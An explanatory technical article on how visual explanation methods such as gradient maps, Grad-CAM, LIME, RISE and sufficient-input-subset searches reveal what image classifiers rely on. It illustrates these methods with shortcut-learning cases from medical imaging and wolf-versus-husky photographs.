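# Visual explanation methods for checking what image classifiers rely on

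## What it means for a classifier to rely on the right part of an image

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky", "benign" or "malignant". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers adjust a network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it labels a large set of example images correctly, rather than writing rules for recognising a wolf. They can't tell from this training alone which parts of the images the classifier uses. It may label a photograph of a cow correctly because of the cow, or because the cows in the example images nearly always stood on grass. Visual explanation methods are used to find out which, by turning a classifier's decision into a picture that a person can inspect.

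A classifier relies on a part of an image if changing that part, and nothing else, changes the output. Whether it is the right part is a judgement about the subject, which no calculation on the network can supply. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but it may predict the age in a particular collection of X-rays. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to it is called a spurious cue, and a model that uses one has learned a shortcut.

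### From pixels to class scores

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The classifier in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses VGG16, a standard network design that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is 150,528 numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the layer before it. Numbers in the early layers increase where there are edges or patches of colour, and later layers combine these into numbers that increase where there are larger patterns, such as fur or an ear.

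By the end the grid has shrunk to a list of features. In the network that Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, applied to hip X-rays, an image of 299 by 299 pixels becomes 2,048 small maps of 8 by 8 cells, and averaging each map leaves 2,048 numbers. A classifier's last step typically multiplies the features by a set of weights for each label and adds up the products. The sum for label $c$ is its logit, $z_c$, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

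$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two labels and logits of 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score. Anyone reading an explanation should know which one it explains, because a label's probability also rises when its own logit stays the same and the other label's logit falls.

This arithmetic does not distinguish the animal from its surroundings. The averaging step in the hip network counts all 64 cells of a map equally, whether they cover bone or the edge of the film. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the example images. If snow predicts the label as well as the muzzle does, weights that respond to snow lower the error just as well.

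### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

Developers usually check a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of images held back from training that it labels correctly. But they often make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so a cue that predicts the label in the training images also predicts it in the test images.

Nauta and colleagues used skin images from a public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), comprising 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign cases. Coloured calibration patches appear in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A program could therefore classify about 41% of the collection correctly by calling every image with a patch benign, without using the lesion. Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets puts the same pattern in both. Nauta and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier trained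 on these images based its benign predictions partly on the patches. When they inserted patches into malignant images, misdiagnoses rose significantly.

*CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, cites a finding by Bissoto and colleagues that classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the image. *CAMEO* attributes this to rulers, ink markings, hair and frame borders. Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, though, because the right part of an image can extend beyond the outline of the object. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) notes that classifiers may use information in the skin around a lesion, so removing the surroundings can harm performance.

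Test accuracy can even rank the worse of two models higher. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the raw messages, the other on a version with many of the words that would not generalize to other texts removed. One of the odd regularities in the raw data was that the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The raw-data classifier was more accurate on held-out messages from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). The web pages exposed the problem because they lacked the misleading cues, but a developer who does not suspect a cue has no particular reason to collect such a test set.

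### Snow, rulers and scanners

The best-known image shortcut comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations from LIME, a method that marks the image patches contributing to a label, three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow.

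That is a large shift, but the students answered the same questions twice about the same images, and no comparison group took a second look without the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had also made the classifier bad on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers take shortcuts. The shortcut was in a small statistical model fitted to 20 photographs, using features from an early layer of Inception, a large network from Google. Later accounts tend to blur this; Adebayo and colleagues, for example, describe the case as Inception's reliance on snow. Other experimenters go further and add the cue to the training images, for instance by pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of one class. They then know what the model relies on before they test an explanation of it.

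Rulers in skin-cancer photographs became associated with malignancy through ordinary clinical practice. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who helped train a skin-cancer classifier on 129,000 images, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them. Lesions photographed with rulers were therefore more often malignant, and the algorithm became more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it. Novoa gave no figure for the effect.

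Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a different, commercially approved system in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). Without a bar, the system correctly cleared 94 of the 107 moles (87.9%). With four of the six bars, it cleared between 0 and 47 (43.9%). The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. Since the lesions were the same each time, the bars must have caused the extra false alarms, so this evidence is much firmer than Novoa's recollection. It is less certain why the system responds to bars this way, because its training data are proprietary, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out.

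The hip-fracture case is the hardest of the three to see in an image. Badgeley and colleagues measured their model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without; 0.5 is chance level. The model reached 0.78. Features from the same network also identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. To learn whether the model was detecting fractures or the circumstances around them, the researchers built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on more and more variables. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. When they matched on hospital variables as well, it fell to 0.52, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

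The fall to 0.52 cannot be attributed to the scanner alone, because the last step matched the scanner together with the department, the priority of the order and other hospital variables. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as reliance on the scanner type, and others have repeated this. The result also does not hold for all hip-fracture models. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to another team's model, with data from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although there were fewer variables to match on. In the preprint of their study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) suggest several reasons, including that the Adelaide patients all came from emergency departments and that the other model zoomed in on the hip joint before classifying.

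This finding did not come from a visual explanation, and one might not have helped, because a scanner may leave its trace in the contrast or grain of the whole X-ray rather than in a distinct shape like a ruler. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME has a similar limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

### Three kinds of picture

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, rates each pixel or region by how strongly the class score depends on it, usually with colours laid over the photograph. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 melanoma classifiers and found that models with the same AUC of 85% could have quite different heatmaps. One model's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, and Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned a spurious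 cue. They may well be right, but they did not change the corners to see whether the label would change too. *CAMEO* reports that one heatmap method, GradCAM++, kept highlighting a ruler in the corner of skin images, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. If that explanation is right, the highlight alone is poor evidence that the classifier used the ruler.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A heatmap centred on the lesion is plausible whether or not it is faithful.

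The next kind of picture shows only part of the photograph. A mask determines which pixels stay visible, and a fill, such as black, the average colour, a blur or generated content, replaces the rest. If the classifier's decision stays the same, the visible pixels are a sufficient pixel set. The set is minimal if removing any more pixels would change the decision. Which pixels are sufficient depends on the fill. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked is also an out-of-distribution image, one unlike those the model was trained on, so the blanking itself may affect the score.

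A reconstruction shows what a network's internal activations preserve of an image, which might be the shape of an animal or only the texture of its coat. An algorithm adjusts a new image until it produces nearly the same activations as the original, and a person then compares the two images. Any differences between them had little effect on the activations.

### A fox in four regions

Importance can mean at least three things, which an invented example helps distinguish. A photograph of a fox has four regions: face, body, grass and sky. A classifier gives it a fox score of 0.95. Someone hides every combination of regions with the same fill and records the score each time. The classifier's decision remains "fox" as long as the score is at least 0.90.

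| Visible regions | Fox score | Decision kept? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 | yes |
| Any set that includes the face | at least 0.91 | yes |
| Body and grass, with or without sky | 0.90 | yes |
| Grass, with or without sky | 0.45 | no |
| Body, with or without sky | 0.40 | no |
| Sky alone | 0.02 | no |

A picture that is all fill scores close to zero.

Sensitivity is how much the class score changes when one part of the image changes. (Medical papers use the same word for the share of sick patients that a test detects.) The score's sensitivity to one part can depend on what else is visible. In the full photograph, hiding the face lowers the score by 0.05, from 0.95 to 0.90, and hiding any other single region lowers it by 0.04 at most. But once the face is hidden, hiding the grass as well lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40. A heatmap made from the four single-region drops would be nearly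 flat, and a reader might wrongly take it to mean that no region matters much.

A set of regions is sufficient if it keeps the decision on its own. The face does, with a score of at least 0.91, and removing it leaves only fill, so {face} is a minimal sufficient set. Body and grass together also keep the decision, with a score of exactly 0.90, but the score falls to 0.45 without the body and 0.40 without the grass. So {body, grass} is also minimal, even though it is not the smallest sufficient set. There are no other minimal sets, because every other set that keeps the decision contains one of these two plus at least one unnecessary region.

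A region is necessary if replacing it with the fill, while the rest of the photograph stays visible, changes the decision. With only the face hidden, the score is still 0.90. With only the body, the grass or the sky hidden, the score is at least 0.91 because the face is still visible. No single region is therefore necessary, even though the face is sufficient by itself. Some pairs are necessary, since the score is 0.45 with the face and body both hidden and 0.40 with the face and grass both hidden.

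An auditor rarely has the whole table. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. An auditor of the fox classifier might likewise have only one picture, with the face visible, everything else grey and a score above 0.90. The auditor would want to know whether this picture supports conclusions about photographs that nobody has taken yet, for example that the classifier would recognise a fox on snow and would not find one in a meadow where a red-brown dog has its head down in the grass.

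## Making a heatmap

An auditor who has the fox classifier itself could fill in the whole table of visible and hidden regions, because four regions make only 16 combinations. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, too many for any computer to try every combination. Heatmap methods need less computation because they use either the slope of the class score at the photograph or a sample of the combinations. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single score can be divided among many inputs in infinitely many ways. Each method adds assumptions to settle on one division, so two correctly written programs can produce different heatmaps of the same decision.

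### The input gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. A slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into a heatmap by treating the network as a linear formula in the immediate neighbourhood of a photograph $I_0$:

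$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for label $c$, and $w$ holds the slopes. After a forward run, one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the weights during training. Each pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value as the pixel's brightness in the heatmap.

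Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a pixel can be bright in the heatmap even if brightening it in the image would lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this still gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They suggest that the sign often depends on the surroundings. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are labelled "ball". They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

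Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, and the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the network kept giving the correct label. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to $n$ copies of the photograph and average the gradient maps $M_c$ of the copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

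Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed the map little. *SmoothGrad* judged the maps by eye because it had no correct answer to compare them with, so the experiment shows that they became more plausible, but not whether they became more faithful to the model. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, and calculates that this itself introduces noise into almost every SmoothGrad map.

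### Integrated Gradients

A slope can also be zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient map would show $x$ as unimportant, even though returning $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the slope over slightly noisy copies of the input doesn't help, because the slope is zero for those copies too.

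Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and fades it into the photograph $x$ in a straight line. It averages each input's slope over the whole fade and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so their product is 1, which is the full change in the output.

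The values always add up in this way. Over one small step of the fade, the score changes by the sum, across all inputs, of slope times movement. Adding up the steps gives the total change from baseline to photograph. Integrated Gradients performs the same addition but keeps a separate running total for each input, so the totals must satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the true difference, and they advise adding steps if the sum is too far off. This check catches only numerical errors, because a curved path from the same baseline would give individual pixels different values but the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four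 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain new sets of conditions.

The baseline also limits what the heatmap can highlight. A pixel with the same colour as the baseline always gets a value of zero, even if the network relies on it, because the pixel doesn't change between the baseline and the image. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which can never be bright in a map made with a black baseline.

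### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps, the small grids of numbers inside a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type of network described so far. They use the last convolutional layer, where the numbers respond to large patterns but still have a position in the image. The program runs the photograph through the network and stores the feature maps $A^k$. It then runs backwards from the logit $y^c$, only as far as that layer, to get a slope for every cell. The average slope over the $Z$ cells of a map becomes the map's weight:

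$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The program computes the weighted sum of the maps and sets every negative cell in the sum to zero, which gives the heatmap $L^c$. It then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph and lays it on top.

Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to show what the last step does. Suppose one has a 2 in the top left corner and a weight of 1, and the other has a 4 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.5:

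$$1\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.5\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom right corner counts against the label as strongly as the top left counts for it, but in the finished map it looks the same as the two corners that have no effect. If the label were "malignant", the top left might contain the lesion and the bottom right one of the coloured calibration patches that lead skin classifiers towards "benign". The heatmap would then make the model appear to rely only on the lesion.

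Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and without this step their maps located the labelled object less accurately. That justifies the step for finding the object, but not for finding every cue the model uses. Their paper's remedy is to make a second map with the sign of the gradients reversed. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and the second map has a 2 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere.

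Averaging the slopes loses information too. If a feature map has a slope of 1 in one cell, −1 in another and 0 in the rest, its weight is zero and it drops out of the sum. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, note that averaging treats a feature map as equally important everywhere, which suits a small tumour less well than an object that fills the frame. An earlier variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own slope before adding up the maps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates the main spatial pattern in the slopes and combines layers with finer grids, which takes about 3% more computing time than Grad-CAM. It outperformed the best competing method by 8.1% to 20.6% on objects covering less than a tenth of the image, and by 4.5% on those covering more than a third.

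The finer grids matter because a heatmap cannot show detail smaller than one cell. In VGG16, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph, so a small hospital tag may fit inside a single cell. Enlarging the map smooths its contours and makes it look more precise than it is.

Even a coarse heatmap can expose a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image-search results for each. The model classified 82% of the test images correctly, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The gender imbalance and the original model's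 errors, which included labelling several women doctors as nurses, are better evidence that it relied on gender than the heatmaps alone.

### LIME and RISE

The methods described so far all need the network's weights, or at least software that can compute gradients through the network. A commercial product may give access only to its outputs, in which case an auditor has to hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

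LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used in the husky experiment, first divides the photograph into super-pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each. Then it fits a linear model $g$, which has one weight per patch and predicts the score by adding up the weights of the visible patches. The fit minimises

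$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for a copy $z$, and $z'$ lists which patches are visible in it. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more influence to copies at a small distance $D$ from the original. To keep the result readable, LIME retains only a limited number of patches, ten in the example that Ribeiro and colleagues show for the Inception network. They display the patches with positive weights and grey out the rest, so evidence against the label can disappear here as it does in Grad-CAM. One Inception explanation took them about ten minutes in 2016.

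Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without patches and without a fitted model. Their program draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, sets each to 1 or 0 with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random distance. Multiplying the photograph by this soft mask $M_i$ dims the hidden parts to black. After $N$ masks, the value of pixel $\lambda$ is

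$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average of the mask values. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is simply the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. Even so, some of their maps have a noisy background, because the masks are only a sample.

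The fox photograph shows how much these numbers depend on the method. In the table below, the photograph's four regions are the patches, and all 16 combinations count equally. The table rounds every score with the face visible to 0.93 and the score of pure fill to 0. The linear fit includes a constant.

| Region | Drop when hidden alone | Weight in a linear fit, as in LIME | Average score while visible, as in RISE |
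|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Grass | at most 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Body | at most 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Sky | at most 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

(The drops come from the unrounded scores.) The sky contributes almost nothing, but it gets 0.69 in the last column because half of the combinations that include it also include the face. A RISE value is therefore meaningful only relative to the other values in the same map.

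The linear fit has a different weakness. It has to give the grass a single weight, here 0.24, even though the grass matters much more once the face is hidden. LIME counts copies close to the original more heavily, which would pull the weights towards the nearly flat column of single drops. How far depends on $\sigma$, a setting that readers of the finished picture rarely see.

All three columns are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices like these, including the baseline, the path and how to sample hidden parts, and propose that every study report them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations gave the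 same order of importance.

The methods also differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Access needed | Runs for one heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | gradients down to the pixels | one forward and one backward |
| SmoothGrad | gradients down to the pixels | about 50 forward and backward |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients down to the pixels | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and their gradients | one forward and part of one backward |
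| LIME | outputs only | 1,000 forward in the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues |
| RISE | outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |

### What changes for vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which the last step uses to compute the logits. In every attention layer, each token takes in information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes separately for each image.

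The input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and RISE work on vision transformers without any change to their formulas, which involve only pixels and scores. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the feature maps. The usual procedure is to take the tokens at some layer, drop the class token and arrange the remaining 196 patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid. Each token is a list of numbers, and the values at the same position in every list form one feature map.

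The choice of layer is less obvious in a vision transformer than in a CNN. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe six places within a single transformer block where a program could take the numbers, each giving the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and most did not fully explain how. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam takes the tokens just before a block's attention step. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) takes them after the last block.

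The choice of layer can determine whether Grad-CAM produces a blank map for a transformer. If the classifier reads only the class token after the last block, the patch tokens at that point no longer affect the score. The score's gradients with respect to those tokens are all zero, so averaging them leaves the map blank. Readers of a report that uses Grad-CAM on a transformer should therefore check which layer it used.

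Other methods use the attention proportions directly. Attention rollout combines them across layers. If $A_L$ is the table of proportions in layer $L$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, then

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The formula includes the identity matrix $I$ because each token also keeps what it already held, and it assumes an equal mixture of old and new. In the final table, the class token's row gives one number per patch. The calculation uses no label, so the map for "fox" is identical to the map for "dog". Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, accept this for photographs that contain a single labelled bird. It is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know whether the grass supports "fox" in particular.

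Kibria and Lafond therefore also use a gradient-weighted rollout, which multiplies the attention proportions by the gradients of the chosen label's logit. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compares plain and gradient-weighted rollout on medical scans and describes plain rollout as noisier and more diffuse. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) presents a method that first estimates from the gradients how relevant each token is to the label, then uses that estimate in the rollout at every layer.

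Several newer transformers restrict attention to small windows or replace it with operations that need less compute, so rollout is undefined for them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers. Rollout and AttnLRP, which passes the score back through the attention layers by fixed rules, each worked on only one of the seven, ViT-B/16. The ranking of methods on CNNs did not reliably carry over to transformers, so a method's doing well on one kind of network is weak grounds for choosing it for another.

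### Bright pixels, sufficient pixels and necessary pixels

The grass in the fox photograph gets the second-highest value from both the linear fit and the RISE average, so it would be fairly bright in either heatmap. Yet the grass is neither sufficient nor necessary for the decision, which changes when only the grass is visible and stays the same when only the grass is hidden. Its value comes from the combinations of visible regions in which it helps, especially those with the body visible and the face hidden, and a single number per region cannot show which combinations those are.

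A pixel can be dark in a heatmap even when the classifier needs it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline to these values, Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire output of 1 and assigns nothing to $x_2$. But resetting $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so $x_2$ is necessary too. The Shapley-Shubik value, a method from economics, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective" and that their method does not address interactions between inputs. To find out whether a group of pixels is enough to keep the label, an auditor has to hide all the others and run the classifier.

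## Finding the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label

Testing one group of pixels takes a single run of the classifier, but a photograph has far too many groups to test them all, so the method has to choose which ones to test. Search methods test a small selection and return a picture of a set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this picture by running the classifier on it and looking at the label, which is not possible with a heatmap.

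### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define the goal for any model that outputs a score. Let $f$ be the class score and $x_S$ the photograph with everything outside the set $S$ masked. A threshold $\tau$, such as 0.90, fixes what counts as keeping the decision. Then $S$ is a sufficient input subset, or SIS, if

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_T) < \tau \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S$$

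The condition on the left makes the set sufficient and the one on the right makes it minimal.

Their program looks for such a set by backward selection. Starting from the whole photograph, it tries hiding each pixel in turn, then permanently hides the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until all of them are hidden. It then restores the pixels one at a time, in the reverse of the order in which it hid them, and stops as soon as the score reaches $\tau$.

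On the fox photograph, with regions in place of pixels and a threshold of 0.90, hiding the face always lowers the score the most, so the program hides it last. Restoring the face alone brings the score back to at least 0.91, which makes {face} the first set. The program then masks the face permanently and starts again with the other three regions, which still score 0.90 together. It hides the sky, then the body, then the grass. Restoring the grass gives only 0.45, and restoring the body as well gives 0.90, so the second set is {body, grass}. Only the sky remains, with a score of 0.02, and the program stops.

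The program needs to keep hiding pixels after the score falls below the threshold, because the score can recover later when the program hides something that counted against the label. Carter and colleagues worked backwards because a program that started from an empty picture and added the most helpful pixel each time would easily miss two pixels that are useful only together.

The program stops only when the remaining pixels score below the threshold, so hiding all the sets it has found always changes the decision. But the sets never overlap, so the program can miss sets that share pixels with one it has already found. If the classifier needed an ear and either of two eyes to assign a label, the program would find the ear and one eye, mask both, and never report the ear with the other eye. It also returns nothing if an image made entirely of fill already passes the threshold.

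### Batched Gradient SIS

Backward selection on the fox takes 10 runs for the first set and 6 for the second, and the total of 16 is the same as for the whole table. With 20 regions, the first set takes 210 runs, while the whole table would take more than a million. In general, finding the first set takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs for $p$ pixels. This is manageable for the 32 by 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, where one set takes 30 to 60 seconds. An image of 299 by 299 has 89,401 pixels and would take about 4 billion runs.

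A faster version comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Batched Gradient SIS computes the slope of the score with respect to the mask $M$, in which 0 means visible and 1 means hidden:

$$\nabla_M f\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

The slope for a pixel estimates how the score would change if that pixel began to fade into the fill. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the pixels. The program hides the $k$ pixels with the highest slopes, since hiding them should lower the score least, and then recomputes the slopes for the new picture. It repeats this until everything is hidden, then restores the batches in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold.

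Finding one set this way takes about $p/k$ gradient computations, or about 900 for an image of 299 by 299 pixels with $k = 100$. Carter, Jain and colleagues report in their supplement that ten graphics cards processed 32 such images in one to two minutes.

The program checks the real score before it returns a set, so the set is always sufficient, but it may be larger than one found by the slower method for three reasons. First, the slope measures the effect of starting to fade a pixel, while hiding the pixel replaces it completely with the fill. Second, the slope can be zero for a pixel that matters, as in the one-input network whose output had levelled off. Third, restoring pixels in batches of 100 can bring back many that the label does not need.

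The choice of search also affects where the pixels lie. When Carter, Jain and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10 one pixel at a time, it found sets concentrated near the edges of the images, unlike those from the original search on the same network. Both kinds of set kept the label. In another network, the pixels that survived longest in the original search lay mostly along the bottom border. They suspected that the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. When they broke ties at random on a sample of 1,000 images, the pixels moved towards the centre. The surviving pixels are therefore evidence that those pixels are enough to keep the label, but not that the classifier prefers that part of the image.

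### ReX

Some products return only a label, with no score or gradient. ReX, a tool described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), can still search for a sufficient set of pixels, because it only checks whether each masked picture gets the same label as the original.

ReX cuts the photograph into four rectangles at random. Fifteen combinations leave at least one rectangle visible, and one of those is the whole photograph, so it needs 14 runs to test the rest. It then gives each rectangle a number that the paper calls responsibility. If the smallest sufficient combination containing a rectangle has $m$ members, the rectangle's responsibility is $1/m$. If no minimal combination contains it, the responsibility is zero. For the fox's four regions, this gives 1 for the face, ½ for the body, ½ for the grass and 0 for the sky. (The paper's pseudocode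 retains a different formula from an earlier version, based on how many other regions one must hide before this one becomes decisive. It would give the face ½ too.)

The tool then cuts each successful region into four again and repeats the tests. If two regions are needed together, it keeps one fully visible while dividing the other, then swaps them. By default it follows only the smallest successful combination, so on the fox it would keep dividing the face and ignore the body and grass. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility. The tool divides each piece's responsibility evenly among its pixels.

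The first random cut strongly affects the result. For example, a cut through the middle of the decisive object could make all four rectangles look equally important. By default, ReX therefore repeats the process from 20 different random cuts and averages the maps. Chockler and colleagues show this on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. After one round the map is crude, after 10 it has a peak on either side of the person, and after 100 the peak around the rear tyre clearly dominates.

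ReX then ranks the pixels by average responsibility and adds them to a masked picture, highest first, until the classifier gives the original label again. The whole process took about 6 seconds per image, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

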